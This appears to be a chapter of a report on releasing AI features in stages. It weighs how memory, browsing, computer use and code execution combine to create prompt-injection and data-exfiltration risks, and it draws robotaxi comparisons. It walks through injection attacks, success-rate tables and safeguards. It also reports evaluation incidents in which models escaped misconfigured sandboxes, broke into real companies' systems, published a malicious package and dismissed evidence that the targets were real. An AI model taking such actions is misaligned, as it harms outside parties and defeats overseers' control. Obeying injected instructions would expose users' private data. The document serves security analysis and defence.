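As an invented example, suppose H is 200, f is 5% and E is 50%. Without memory, users might have typed something worth stealing into 4% of the conversations, so D is 4% and browsing alone leads to 200 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.2 thefts per million. If memory makes private data always available, D rises to 100% and the rate rises to 5 per million.

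If A is memory and B is browsing, and memory alone causes no thefts of this kind, the interaction formula gives

I(A,B) = 5 − 0 − 0.2 + 0 = 4.8

Adding the separate risks would predict 0.2 thefts per million, a twenty-fifth of the true rate. The interaction accounts for 96% of the risk.

The closest comparison from driving is rain flooding a low road, but that happens by chance, whereas an attacker can look for assistants that have both features and design a web page for them. H and f may therefore rise once someone discovers a gap, and a rate that a company measured last month may be of little use after a method becomes public.

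This also limits what a company can learn by starting with a small group. A few thousand testers will find faults that ordinary requests can trigger, such as the display of paywalled text. They are much less likely to encounter an attack, because criminals have little reason to write one for a feature that few people have. A small release still limits the damage if an attack does occur, but a month without one is weak evidence of what will happen when everyone has the feature. Companies need people to deliberately attack the combination of memory and browsing, as Paul did.

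### A predictable problem with a narrow fix

There is a good case that memory and browsing are a manageable pair, because their interaction could be foreseen from a list of what each feature can read, store and send, without millions of trips or conversations. Anthropic's guide warned that using web fetching where Claude handles "untrusted input alongside sensitive data" created a risk of exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Willison quoted that warning on September 10, 2025, the day before Anthropic began offering memory to workplace teams. OpenAI had launched its ChatGPT agent without memory that July because of a similar concern.

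Checking properties is also quicker than checking every combination of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, but a table with three properties for each feature has only 30 entries. When a company adds a feature, it can fill in a new row and see whether the product now has all three properties.

Such a table identifies the danger but doesn't show whether a particular safeguard works. Willison, who knew the trifecta better than almost anyone, quoted Anthropic's rule on web addresses in full and still thought it would prevent theft. Only an actual attack revealed the weakness. The "possibly" entries in the table above therefore need the most testing.

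The combination is dangerous because its risk factors multiply, but this also makes it easier to fix, since lowering one factor lowers the whole rate in proportion. If the narrower rule cut E from 50% to 1%, the rate with both features would fall from 5 thefts per million to 0.1. Users would keep their memories and could still browse, with the minor inconvenience that Claude couldn't follow some links. Vendors promptly fixed almost all the earlier cases on Willison's list, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode also restricts that route. The DMV had no comparably small fix available when Waymo's cars entered freeway roadworks, so it barred them from every freeway in California.

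A company might instead try to reduce f by making the model better at ignoring hostile instructions. Anthropic commissioned tests of this in Claude Code, its programming tool, and Willison discusses the tests in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an additional safety system. If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the attempts drew on only 72 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 720 different attacks would. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and results for a programming tool may not carry over to an assistant with years of personal memories.

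The known losses have also been small. Paul's demonstration exposed Paul's own details, and neither Paul nor Willison reports a criminal using the same gap. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen" through this general kind of attack. No large theft through memory and browsing appears to have been reported since.

A larger exposure of Claude conversations in July 2026 came from one feature, sharing, and required neither memory nor browsing. In *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, Nolan (2026) reports that chats appeared in Google search results, some reportedly with names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. A company that concentrated on combinations of features could still miss a serious fault in one of them.

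The lack of known victims is reassuring, but less so than a low crash count would be for a robotaxi, because people notice crashes. In a leak like the one Paul demonstrated, the user sees an ordinary-looking answer, and someone who later suffers identity theft may never connect it to a chat. Searching its own records of the pages Claude opened for suspicious patterns would give Anthropic better evidence than waiting for complaints.

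### How the features meet the four tests

Neither label is exact. In the Claude app, turning on web search also enabled the tool that fetched whole pages, so one switch released two abilities. The fix then changed which links Claude could open, but the feature kept the same name. "Browsing with links from the user and from search results" describes the step much more exactly than "browsing", and a security test would need that description.

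The label "memory" covers an even wider range of features. In ChatGPT, it first meant a list of saved notes and later also included insights from all of a user's past conversations. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory from chat to Cowork, its product for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a single memory that both products use. Something a user tells Claude in chat may therefore be available in a later task that uses different tools. Testing memory and browsing in chat would not cover those tools.

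Limits on browsing are easy to enforce. OpenAI withdrew the feature completely in 2023, and Anthropic can restrict web addresses in software without relying on the model's judgement. Memory is also easy to switch off, and both companies offer private chats that neither use nor add to it. Removing stored memories takes more care. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not erase the memories ChatGPT formed from it, so the user has to delete those separately. Neither company can retrieve details that have already reached an attacker.

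Memory and web browsing are risky in combination unless the company stops the assistant from sending remembered information to outside websites. The company could also leave a user's memory out of any conversation that opens an unfamiliar website, but this would make the assistant less useful for personal requests, such as finding a restaurant that suits the user's diet.

Stability is the hardest test for memory because its contents accumulate even if the company changes nothing. Suppose, with another invented figure, that each conversation has a 1% chance of revealing the answer to one of the user's security questions. After n conversations, the chance that memory could contain the answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after 10 conversations, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. A thief therefore has far more to gain from an older account, even with the same feature and settings.

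Early tests of memory therefore take place when it is least dangerous. The people who tried ChatGPT's memory in February 2024 began with nothing stored, and a trial of a few weeks could not show the risk from several years of conversations. Newer users may not start empty, since Axios reports that people can import memories from another assistant into Claude. A company could test the risk of long histories directly by giving trial accounts large, invented ones before attacking them.

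Restricting what is kept in memory can slow the growth in risk. Since August 2026, Claude has by default left sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics out of memory, and it never stores government identification numbers. These rules would reduce the harm from some leaks, but they do not cover a person's name, employer or hometown. Paul obtained those details, which are also among the most useful for an assistant to remember.

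## Computer use: agents that operate a browser or desktop

Claude leaked details from its memory just by opening web pages. A model with computer use can also send an email, change a setting or place an order through the pages it opens. Anthropic launched computer use for Claude in autumn 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025, as The Decoder reported.

### How the loop works

A computer-use model works in a loop. A program takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing a line of text. The program carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or stops for the user's input. To book a restaurant table, for example, the model might click on a search box, type a name, read the results, choose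 a time and then check that the site accepted the booking.

Willison reproduced some of the commands that Operator's model could use, which were ordinary mouse and keyboard operations such as pressing keys, typing text and dragging along a path. A model can reach almost any function with these few commands, because people operate most software with a mouse and keyboard. To send email through a connected app, a model needs a function that someone has built for that purpose, and the developer can later remove it. With computer use, the model doesn't need that function, because it can click "Send" in any mailbox the user has open.

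In December 2025, Willison used Claude's browser extension to find a setting for a personal website. Willison was logged in to an account with Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, so Claude could use the account pages and found the setting there. Willison watched Claude "like a hawk" and remained sceptical of browser agents, but called the experience very positive.

Computer use can also restore functions that a company has switched off as separate features. An assistant without memory can open the user's mailbox and read ten years of messages, and one without code execution can open a website that runs code. Computer use alone can supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta, since a logged-in browser gives the assistant access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send messages.

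Whatever appears on the screen goes back into the model, including text an attacker wrote. Anthropic says browsers are especially exposed to prompt injection because any page, embedded document or advertisement can carry hostile instructions, and because a model that follows them can take many different actions.

### The Claude for Chrome pilot

In August 2025, Anthropic began testing an extension that let Claude operate the Chrome browser. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company offered the extension to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, with a waiting list. It wanted trusted testers who did not use their browsers for safety-critical or otherwise sensitive work.

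Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content. Users could grant or revoke access to individual sites, and Claude asked for confirmation before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data.

Before the pilot, Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases based on 29 scenarios. Without the safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking. The new safeguards stopped that attack and reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%, below the rate for Claude's older computer-use feature.

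Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including instructions hidden in invisible form fields, web addresses and tab titles. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero, compared with 11.2% for hostile instructions in general. This suggests that known tricks are easier to stop.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". The figure is the chance that an attack works once Claude encounters it. That would be intolerable for a user who often met attacks, but most pages contain none. Anthropic also ran the tests in an autonomous mode that skipped most confirmations, whereas the default settings kept the user more involved.

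Confirmations help more when people read them carefully. If Claude always asked and users rejected nine harmful requests in ten, the 11.2% would fall to about 1.1%. If they rejected only half, it would fall to 5.6%. SiliconANGLE (2025) warned that all computer users eventually develop automation bias and start to ignore such prompts. A short pilot with careful volunteers may therefore make confirmations look more effective than they would be after a year of daily use.

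Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers when it released Claude Opus 4.5. By then it had better safeguards as well as a better model, and Anthropic published figures that separate the two. An automated attacker, with 100 attempts in each test environment, produced these success rates:

| Model | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 2.0% |
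| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% |

These are the four rates that the interaction formula compares, and the two improvements combine almost exactly by multiplication. On Sonnet 4, the new safeguards let through about 19% of the attacks that the old ones missed, and 19% of 7.6% is 1.4%. Most of the gain came from the safeguards. Anthropic noted that an attack success rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

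### The same feature with different models

In 2026, changing the model had much larger effects. VentureBeat reported that in February a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical screen, but none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's April results, gives an attack success rate of 0.43% for Claude Mythos Preview on screen-based tasks.

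In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared four models in the same browser product and the same 129 test environments. It tested desktop use separately, with 14 scenarios. The safeguards included probes, which check incoming content for hidden instructions. The strongest setting, auto mode, adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning switched on.

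| Model | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode | Desktop, no safeguards | Desktop, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 0.82% | 0.46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 2.25% | 1.46% |

Without safeguards, an attack in the browser was 34 times as likely to succeed against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 in the browser but much better on the desktop, where it beat Sonnet 5. The two tests used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a company can't assume that a model that is safer in one setting will be safer in the other.

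A later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, describes how an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over during a task when a classifier flags certain content. Anthropic ran 1,100 attacks in a revised browser test without the probes, and 29 succeeded. Opus 4.8 had taken over in 11% of the attempts, including 20 of the successful ones. Attacks therefore succeeded about 17% of the time when Opus 4.8 took over and less than 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 worked alone. Some of the gap may arise because the classifier selects unusual cases, but a user who chose Fable 5.1 would still have been exposed to the older model's weaknesses.

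Attacks in that test had a success rate of zero against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode. This is strong evidence that the models resist those particular attacks, which Anthropic first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. A new attacker may do much better. In a separate coding test in the same card, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when the security firm Gray Swan used an attacker it had trained for longer on more varied attacks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

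### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched Operator on January 23, 2025, for US ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. It ran in a Chrome browser that OpenAI hosted, and users could take control to enter card details, as Willison described. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covered three kinds of risk: harmful requests, mistakes by the model and prompt injection.

A monitoring model could stop a suspicious task, and users could follow every action in "watch mode" on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI instructed Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as sending a message. The instructions, as quoted in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025), did not require it to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart.

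In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. For a time, developers who used the same feature through OpenAI's API stayed on the older model.

On July 17, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, a feature that reads many sources and writes reports. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that Operator could not write detailed reports, and deep research could not click through websites or reach pages behind a login. Users had also been giving Operator tasks that suited deep research better. The new agent could do both kinds of work, and it also had a terminal for running code and connectors to apps such as Gmail.

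OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher", even with its safeguards, because it had more tools and more users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares the agent with both versions of Operator. The table shows the share of test cases each handled correctly.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
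| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The agent was best at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but it did worse than Operator with o3 on the other three tests. The third test matters most for a product that combines tools, because the attack gets the model to collect information from one place and send it to another. The agent failed it 33% of the time, compared with 25% for Operator with o3. These scores are for the model without the product's monitors, confirmations and other protections.

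OpenAI limited the combination in two ways at launch. It disabled memory to keep attackers from using injected instructions to steal remembered data. It also let the terminal use the network only to download images or certain datasets, such as official government data, and listed this restriction among its protections against prompt injection. A terminal that could contact any server would have given an attacker another way to send data out. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit both limits.

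Turning off memory in the agent was a conditional limit, because ChatGPT users could still have memory in ordinary chats. OpenAI had identified the combination of memory and the agent as dangerous before release and held it back. Waymo did not do this for the combination of freeways and roadworks.

Leaving memory off gave only partial protection, because the agent could still read private data through connectors and on websites where the user had logged in. A mailbox may hold far more of that data than ChatGPT's memory. One reason to treat connectors and memory differently is that users choose which apps to connect, and OpenAI advised them to disconnect any that a task didn't need. Memory would have brought personal details into every task, even one like comparing vacuum cleaner prices. OpenAI's prompt-injection scores do not compare the agent with memory on and off, so it is hard to know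 how much risk leaving it off removed.

OpenAI also kept connectors limited to supplying information. To act on the connected sites, the agent needed the user to log in through its browser. On sensitive sites, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. In tests, the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction and before 91% of the actions that required confirmation, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate.

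The limit on memory seems to have been temporary. An entry in MIT's catalogue of AI agents, written after the release of GPT-5.1, lists chat history and stored memories as available to the agent. The agent's terminal still had limited network access (AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*).

### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, a much broader agent, on July 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), it can gather information from a user's apps and files, produce documents, spreadsheets and websites, and work for hours. It can run scheduled tasks while the user is away. On a desktop computer, it can also use local files and operate other programs in the background by clicking and typing.

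OpenAI first released the web and mobile versions of ChatGPT Work to Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers and planned to add Plus and Business within days. It offered Work in the desktop app on every plan, including the free one. *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of an article by Willison, instead describes the desktop, web and mobile versions as available only to people paying at least $20 a month. OpenAI's announcement is the better source for the launch, though access may have changed by the end of August.

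Users decide what Work may access, when it should check in and when it needs approval to act. Administrators can restrict tools, network access and sensitive actions for a whole organisation. OpenAI also describes "auto-review", in which its most advanced models check important actions involving connected tools before they happen, partly to prevent unauthorised sharing of sensitive information.

Much of the detail about how ChatGPT Work operates comes from outsiders. Shlok (2026) found in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* that the cloud version runs on one computer and controls a browser on another. The browser stays logged in to websites between tasks, but the agent never sees the saved credentials. A permissions list specifies which sites the agent may act on and which it may exchange files with. These protections are useful, but the agent could still misuse an account that is already logged in.

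In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) called Work "an extraordinarily confusing and very powerful product". Willison had to ask the agent for an inventory, which listed 223 tools and 44 skills, according to The AI Wire. Willison had added six of the tools. Willison found no explanation of how Work resists prompt injection, and expected it to use auto-review but could not confirm this.

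OpenAI's launch post mentions auto-review in a passage on security for organisations. The passage refers to connected tools and programming interfaces, so it is unclear whether auto-review also checks clicks in the browser or covers personal accounts. The post gives no figures for how often auto-review stops an attack.

Those 223 tools form 24,753 pairs, so checking each tool for the three trifecta properties is far more practical than testing every pair. OpenAI could check each tool itself, but outsiders would first need a reliable list of the tools.

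| | ChatGPT agent at launch, July 2025 | ChatGPT Work, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Off | Available at the start of a task |
| Network access for code | Certain downloads only | Apparently open by default in the cloud |
| Connected apps | Supply information | Supply information and take actions |
| User's presence | Required on sensitive sites | Not needed for scheduled tasks |

Within a year, OpenAI went from holding back parts of the combination to selling nearly all of it as one product. Better models and automatic checks may justify the change, but a user who switches on Work takes many steps at once. According to Shlok, OpenAI also plans to merge Work with ordinary chat by the end of 2026, which would remove that switch.

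### Blocked websites and robotaxi areas

Blocking a category of website is like keeping a robotaxi out of a district, because software can enforce either limit and a company can relax it gradually. Anthropic has already relaxed one of the pilot's limits. According to *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks permission before it opens financial sites, while adult and piracy sites remain blocked. The extension is available on all paid plans.

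A robotaxi may drive only inside the area on its map, whereas Claude may visit any site that is not on a blocked list. In ODD terms, the map is restrictive and the blocked list is permissive. Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably missed some sites in the blocked categories. Workplace administrators can instead set an allowlist, which is closer to a robotaxi's map because it limits Claude to approved sites.

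Unlike road hazards, attacks can also spread from one site to another. A car that stays out of downtown can't hit a pedestrian there, but Claude can stay off every blocked site and still encounter an attack. Blocking banks limits what an attacker can reach, but hostile instructions can still arrive through an approved site, as they did by email in the mailbox test.

The contents of an approved site can also change at any moment. A robotaxi company can inspect its streets before opening an area, but inspecting a site before approving it won't reveal material that people add later. Anthropic advises users to avoid sites with material from unknown contributors, but that would rule out forums, social networks and many shops with customer reviews.

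### How well computer use works as a step

The term "computer use" is less exact than any driving condition in a robotaxi permit because it describes how the model acts without specifying what it may do. It covers both reading one browser tab and controlling every program on a desktop. A narrower step, such as letting the model fill in forms on ten named sites without submitting them, would be much easier to test.

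It is easy to limit which websites an agent can open, but harder to limit what it does on them. Software that controls an email connector can require approval whenever the model calls the function for sending. When the model works through the screen instead, "Send" and "Save draft" are both clicks at points on the screen, so a model or another program has to work out what each click will do. Switching the feature off also might not restore files that the model had already deleted.

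The risk also depends on accounts and programs the AI company didn't choose. Two people may use the same extension with the same settings, one logged in to a recipe site and the other to a company's payroll. A pilot like Anthropic's, made up of people without sensitive setups, is a sensible way to limit harm, but it provides little evidence about the payroll user.

Computer use also changes over time, even when its name and appearance stay the same. The model and the amount of human supervision may both change between releases or during a task. When Claude's browser panel runs through Cowork, it now screens each action for danger and, by default, approves lower-risk actions automatically. This may protect users better than confirmations they no longer read, but it makes their safety depend more on the model and its classifiers. Anthropic's public safety page still gives an attack success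 rate for Opus 4.8, although the company has since tested several newer models in the same browser product.

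## Code execution, with and without network access

Code execution lets a model write and run its own programs, whereas in computer use it operates programs that other people wrote. The risk of code execution depends largely on whether the model's programs can reach the internet. Companies now treat internet access as a separate setting.

### What a sandbox does

A language model produces only text, so other software has to run its programs. Suppose a user uploads a sales spreadsheet and asks for the average order in each region. The model writes a short program, and the product runs it in a sandbox and sends the output back to the model. If the program fails, the model reads the error message, corrects the code and tries again.

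ChatGPT gained the ability to run code in March 2023 with Code Interpreter, which OpenAI announced together with browsing. It ran Python programs, kept their files during a conversation and let users download the results. OpenAI limited the computing resources of each session and blocked the programs from the internet. It said that blocking internet access made the tool less useful but called this "the right initial tradeoff".

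A cap on time and memory stops a faulty program from running indefinitely, and a separate sandbox for each user keeps programs away from other people's files. Without network access, a program can't damage an outside system or send anyone the spreadsheet. These limits don't make the program correct, so the model can still calculate the wrong average.

Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that by January 2026 ChatGPT's sandbox could now run Bash commands, a standard way to control a computer by typing, and programs in ten more languages. It could also save files from the web and install software through a relay that OpenAI controlled, although programs still couldn't contact outside servers directly. Willison could find no documentation of these changes, which had also reached free accounts.

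### The network as a separate switch

OpenAI gave Codex, its coding agent, internet access on June 3, 2025. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that access was off by default and involved "complex tradeoffs". A user who turns it on can allow every website, only chosen ones, or a preset list of sites where programmers often download software. Willison counted 71 domains on that list and warned that any of them might offer a way to leak data.

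Users can also restrict which types of request Codex sends, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. The strictest setting allows only GET, which retrieves a page or file, HEAD, which retrieves information about it, and OPTIONS, which checks which requests the server accepts. It blocks the types that programs normally use to submit, change or delete data. This makes leaks harder, though a GET request can still carry data out.

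OpenAI illustrates the danger of network access with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug. The bug report contains a command that supposedly reproduces the bug but actually sends details of the user's latest code change to a stranger's server. With the network off, Codex might still run the command, but nothing would leave the sandbox.

Anthropic took a different approach when it gave Claude a similar sandbox on September 9, 2025. Its announcement, *Claude can now create and edit files* (2025), presents the feature as a way to make spreadsheets, slides and documents. It ends with a warning that internet access "may put your data at risk" and advice to monitor chats closely. In *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*, Willison (2025) thought this advice unfairly made users responsible for the problem. Monitoring is also a weak safeguard because a single line in a long program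 can leak data.

When Willison tested Claude's sandbox, it could install software from an approved source but could not reach ordinary websites. Anthropic added network controls six weeks later, when it opened the feature to all paid plans.

| Network setting | Codex in the cloud | Claude's file creation, workplace plans |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Default | Available |
| Listed sites | A ready-made list, the user's own list or both | Software sources only, or with sites the customer adds |
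| Open | All sites | All sites except those on Anthropic's legal blocklist |
| Limits on request type | Yes | None described |

Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* advises cautious organisations to start with network access off, then allow software sources, and finally add sites as they need them. Each customer runs this staged release for itself, and its steps are much easier to describe than "code execution".

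The labels can still mislead. Anthropic says in one place on its help page that the network is off by default for Team customers, and in another that it is on for software sources. It also says that turning the network off "eliminates this risk entirely", but then notes that data can still leave through connections to outside services, which have their own settings. The Codex switch applies only once the agent takes over, and the scripts that prepare its sandbox have full internet access. On a user's own computer, where OpenAI labels network access "Elevated Risk", the rules also apply to any further programs that a command starts.

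### Why code execution is hard to count

Like computer use, code execution can substitute for features a company has withheld, because a program can do whatever its environment permits. Willison observes that an agent with Bash can do almost anything a person could do by typing commands on the same computer.

| Feature | What a program could do instead | What determines whether it can |
|---|---|---|
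| Browsing | Fetch web pages | Network access |
| Memory | Save notes in a file and read them later | Whether files survive between sessions |
| Computer use | Start and control other software | Which programs and accounts it can reach |
| Connected apps | Exchange data with an outside service | Network access and login details |

The 2023 Code Interpreter could do little of this because it had no network access, its files were temporary and it contained no user accounts. OpenAI now offers developers a sandbox that, according to VentureBeat, combines five programming languages, persistent storage and networking in a single tool. A developer who adopts it gets something close to three of the four features in the table at once.

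Ordinary ChatGPT and ChatGPT Work both run code, but they too differ in network access. The AI Wire reports that at the end of August 2026, the ordinary chat sandbox still blocked outgoing connections and seemed to have lost the ability to install software. Programs in Work could contact outside services and download whole software projects. A safety test of code execution in one product would therefore reveal little about the other.

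### How much tools add to a model's score

Tools also change what a model can do, which matters when a company tests a model before deciding which features to give it. Developers often report results with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. The figures below come from the developers' system cards and launch material. R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, collected the figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Vellum, a software company, reports the rest.

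| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Every model scored higher with tools, but GPT-5.5 gained more than twice as much as Fable 5.1. In general, models that scored higher without tools gained less. Mythos 5's lead over GPT-5.5, for example, shrank from 17.6 points without tools to 12.3 with them. A company therefore can't measure the effect of tools on one model and assume the next will gain as much.

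"Tools" on this exam usually includes web search, so these scores don't isolate the gain from running code. The companies may also have set up their tools differently, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards. The narrow range of the best scores with tools may reflect the exam more than the models, since searching and calculating won't help with every question.

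The exam probably also understates what code execution adds, because people can answer its questions with pen and paper. Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, which it could hardly have attempted without a computer.

### When the sandbox was open by mistake

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among test runs its first search had missed.

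All four happened in environments built by one outside partner, Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions set no limits on where it could search and stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

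Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used login details from that system to enter the company's database.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 addresses for a replacement and broke into a real company's systems. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, then entered another organisation's machine.

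In three of the four cases, the model attacked outsiders after failing to complete the task as intended. The open connection would probably have done little harm if the model had found the hidden text where it was supposed to be, and the impossible task would have been harmless in a sealed sandbox. The two faults interacted, as heavy rain and a low-lying road do. Six runs among 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the rate among runs with both faults must be much higher, and Anthropic doesn't report it.

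In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. By September, it had learned more and concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. It described biased reasoning, meaning that a model dismissed evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

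The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the run separately, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its original plan only when it received an explicit message that it had reached a live machine.

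These findings weaken the excuse that the models just believed what Anthropic told them. But Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue a goal beyond the exercise, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The tests ran without the safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic calculated that its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Claude Code's auto mode would have been less consistent, denying 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's.

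In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do this on the real internet.

### A minimal risk condition for an agent

A robotaxi that leaves its ODD should detect the change and reach a minimal risk condition. The models in these tests had left the conditions the exercise assumed, but no automatic stop followed. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be to stop acting outside the sandbox, record what it had done and alert a person.

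Once the early version of Opus 4.6 could no longer reach its target, it used a command that should have ended the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended.

Giving a model a working way to stop can make a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run after adding a command the model could use to end the task, promising no penalty for using it and requiring a valid reason. In replays that started when the model found its target gone, it ended the task within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns only 40% of the time. Without the command, the model backed off in just 5.5% of replays that started when it had recognised the real company.

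An agent's own judgement is still a poor trigger for stopping, since these models explained away the evidence that should have stopped them. Similarly, the Cruise car in San Francisco misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and used the wrong fallback. A monitor that relies on the model's account can repeat the model's error. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it.

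*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate check that Anthropic has since built. When a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is close to a minimal risk condition, and it doesn't depend on the model stopping on its own.

Stopping an agent is usually safer than stopping a car in a freeway lane, but it may not end the harm. If Anthropic had halted Mythos 5 just after it published the package, other computers would still have installed it. Someone would have had to remove the package, cancel the stolen login details and warn the affected company. People should probably do that work, since the model would need more access to the systems it had just attacked.

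### Judging the two versions separately

Code execution without network access is one of the cleaner steps in a staged AI release. A company can state the limit in a sentence and enforce it outside the model, so a hostile instruction can't remove it just by changing the model's behavior. The feature is also easy to turn off, because little will have left the sandbox.

But someone has to check that the sandbox is closed. Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on the configuration of the test environment, and it now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the model has no internet access. It also wants instructions to set a rule, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of asserting that there is no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the rule still makes sense, but a model that was told it had no access may misread what it finds.

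Data can still leave through other features when the network is off. Suppose an attacker who controls a session can get data out through the sandbox's network in 50% of cases and through a connected app in 10%, and that the two are independent. With both available, the attacker succeeds in 55% of cases. Turning off the network reduces this to 10%, which is a large improvement but not the complete protection a user might expect.

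With an open network, code execution fails the test of interaction badly, because it can provide the way to send data out that the lethal trifecta requires and can reproduce features that a company meant to hold back. Withdrawing it won't recall a published package or leaked data. Limiting access to a short list of sites and request types makes the step more precise, though the company has to keep checking what each site allows. Network access can also be dangerous without a configuration mistake. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where it was deliberately given internet access.

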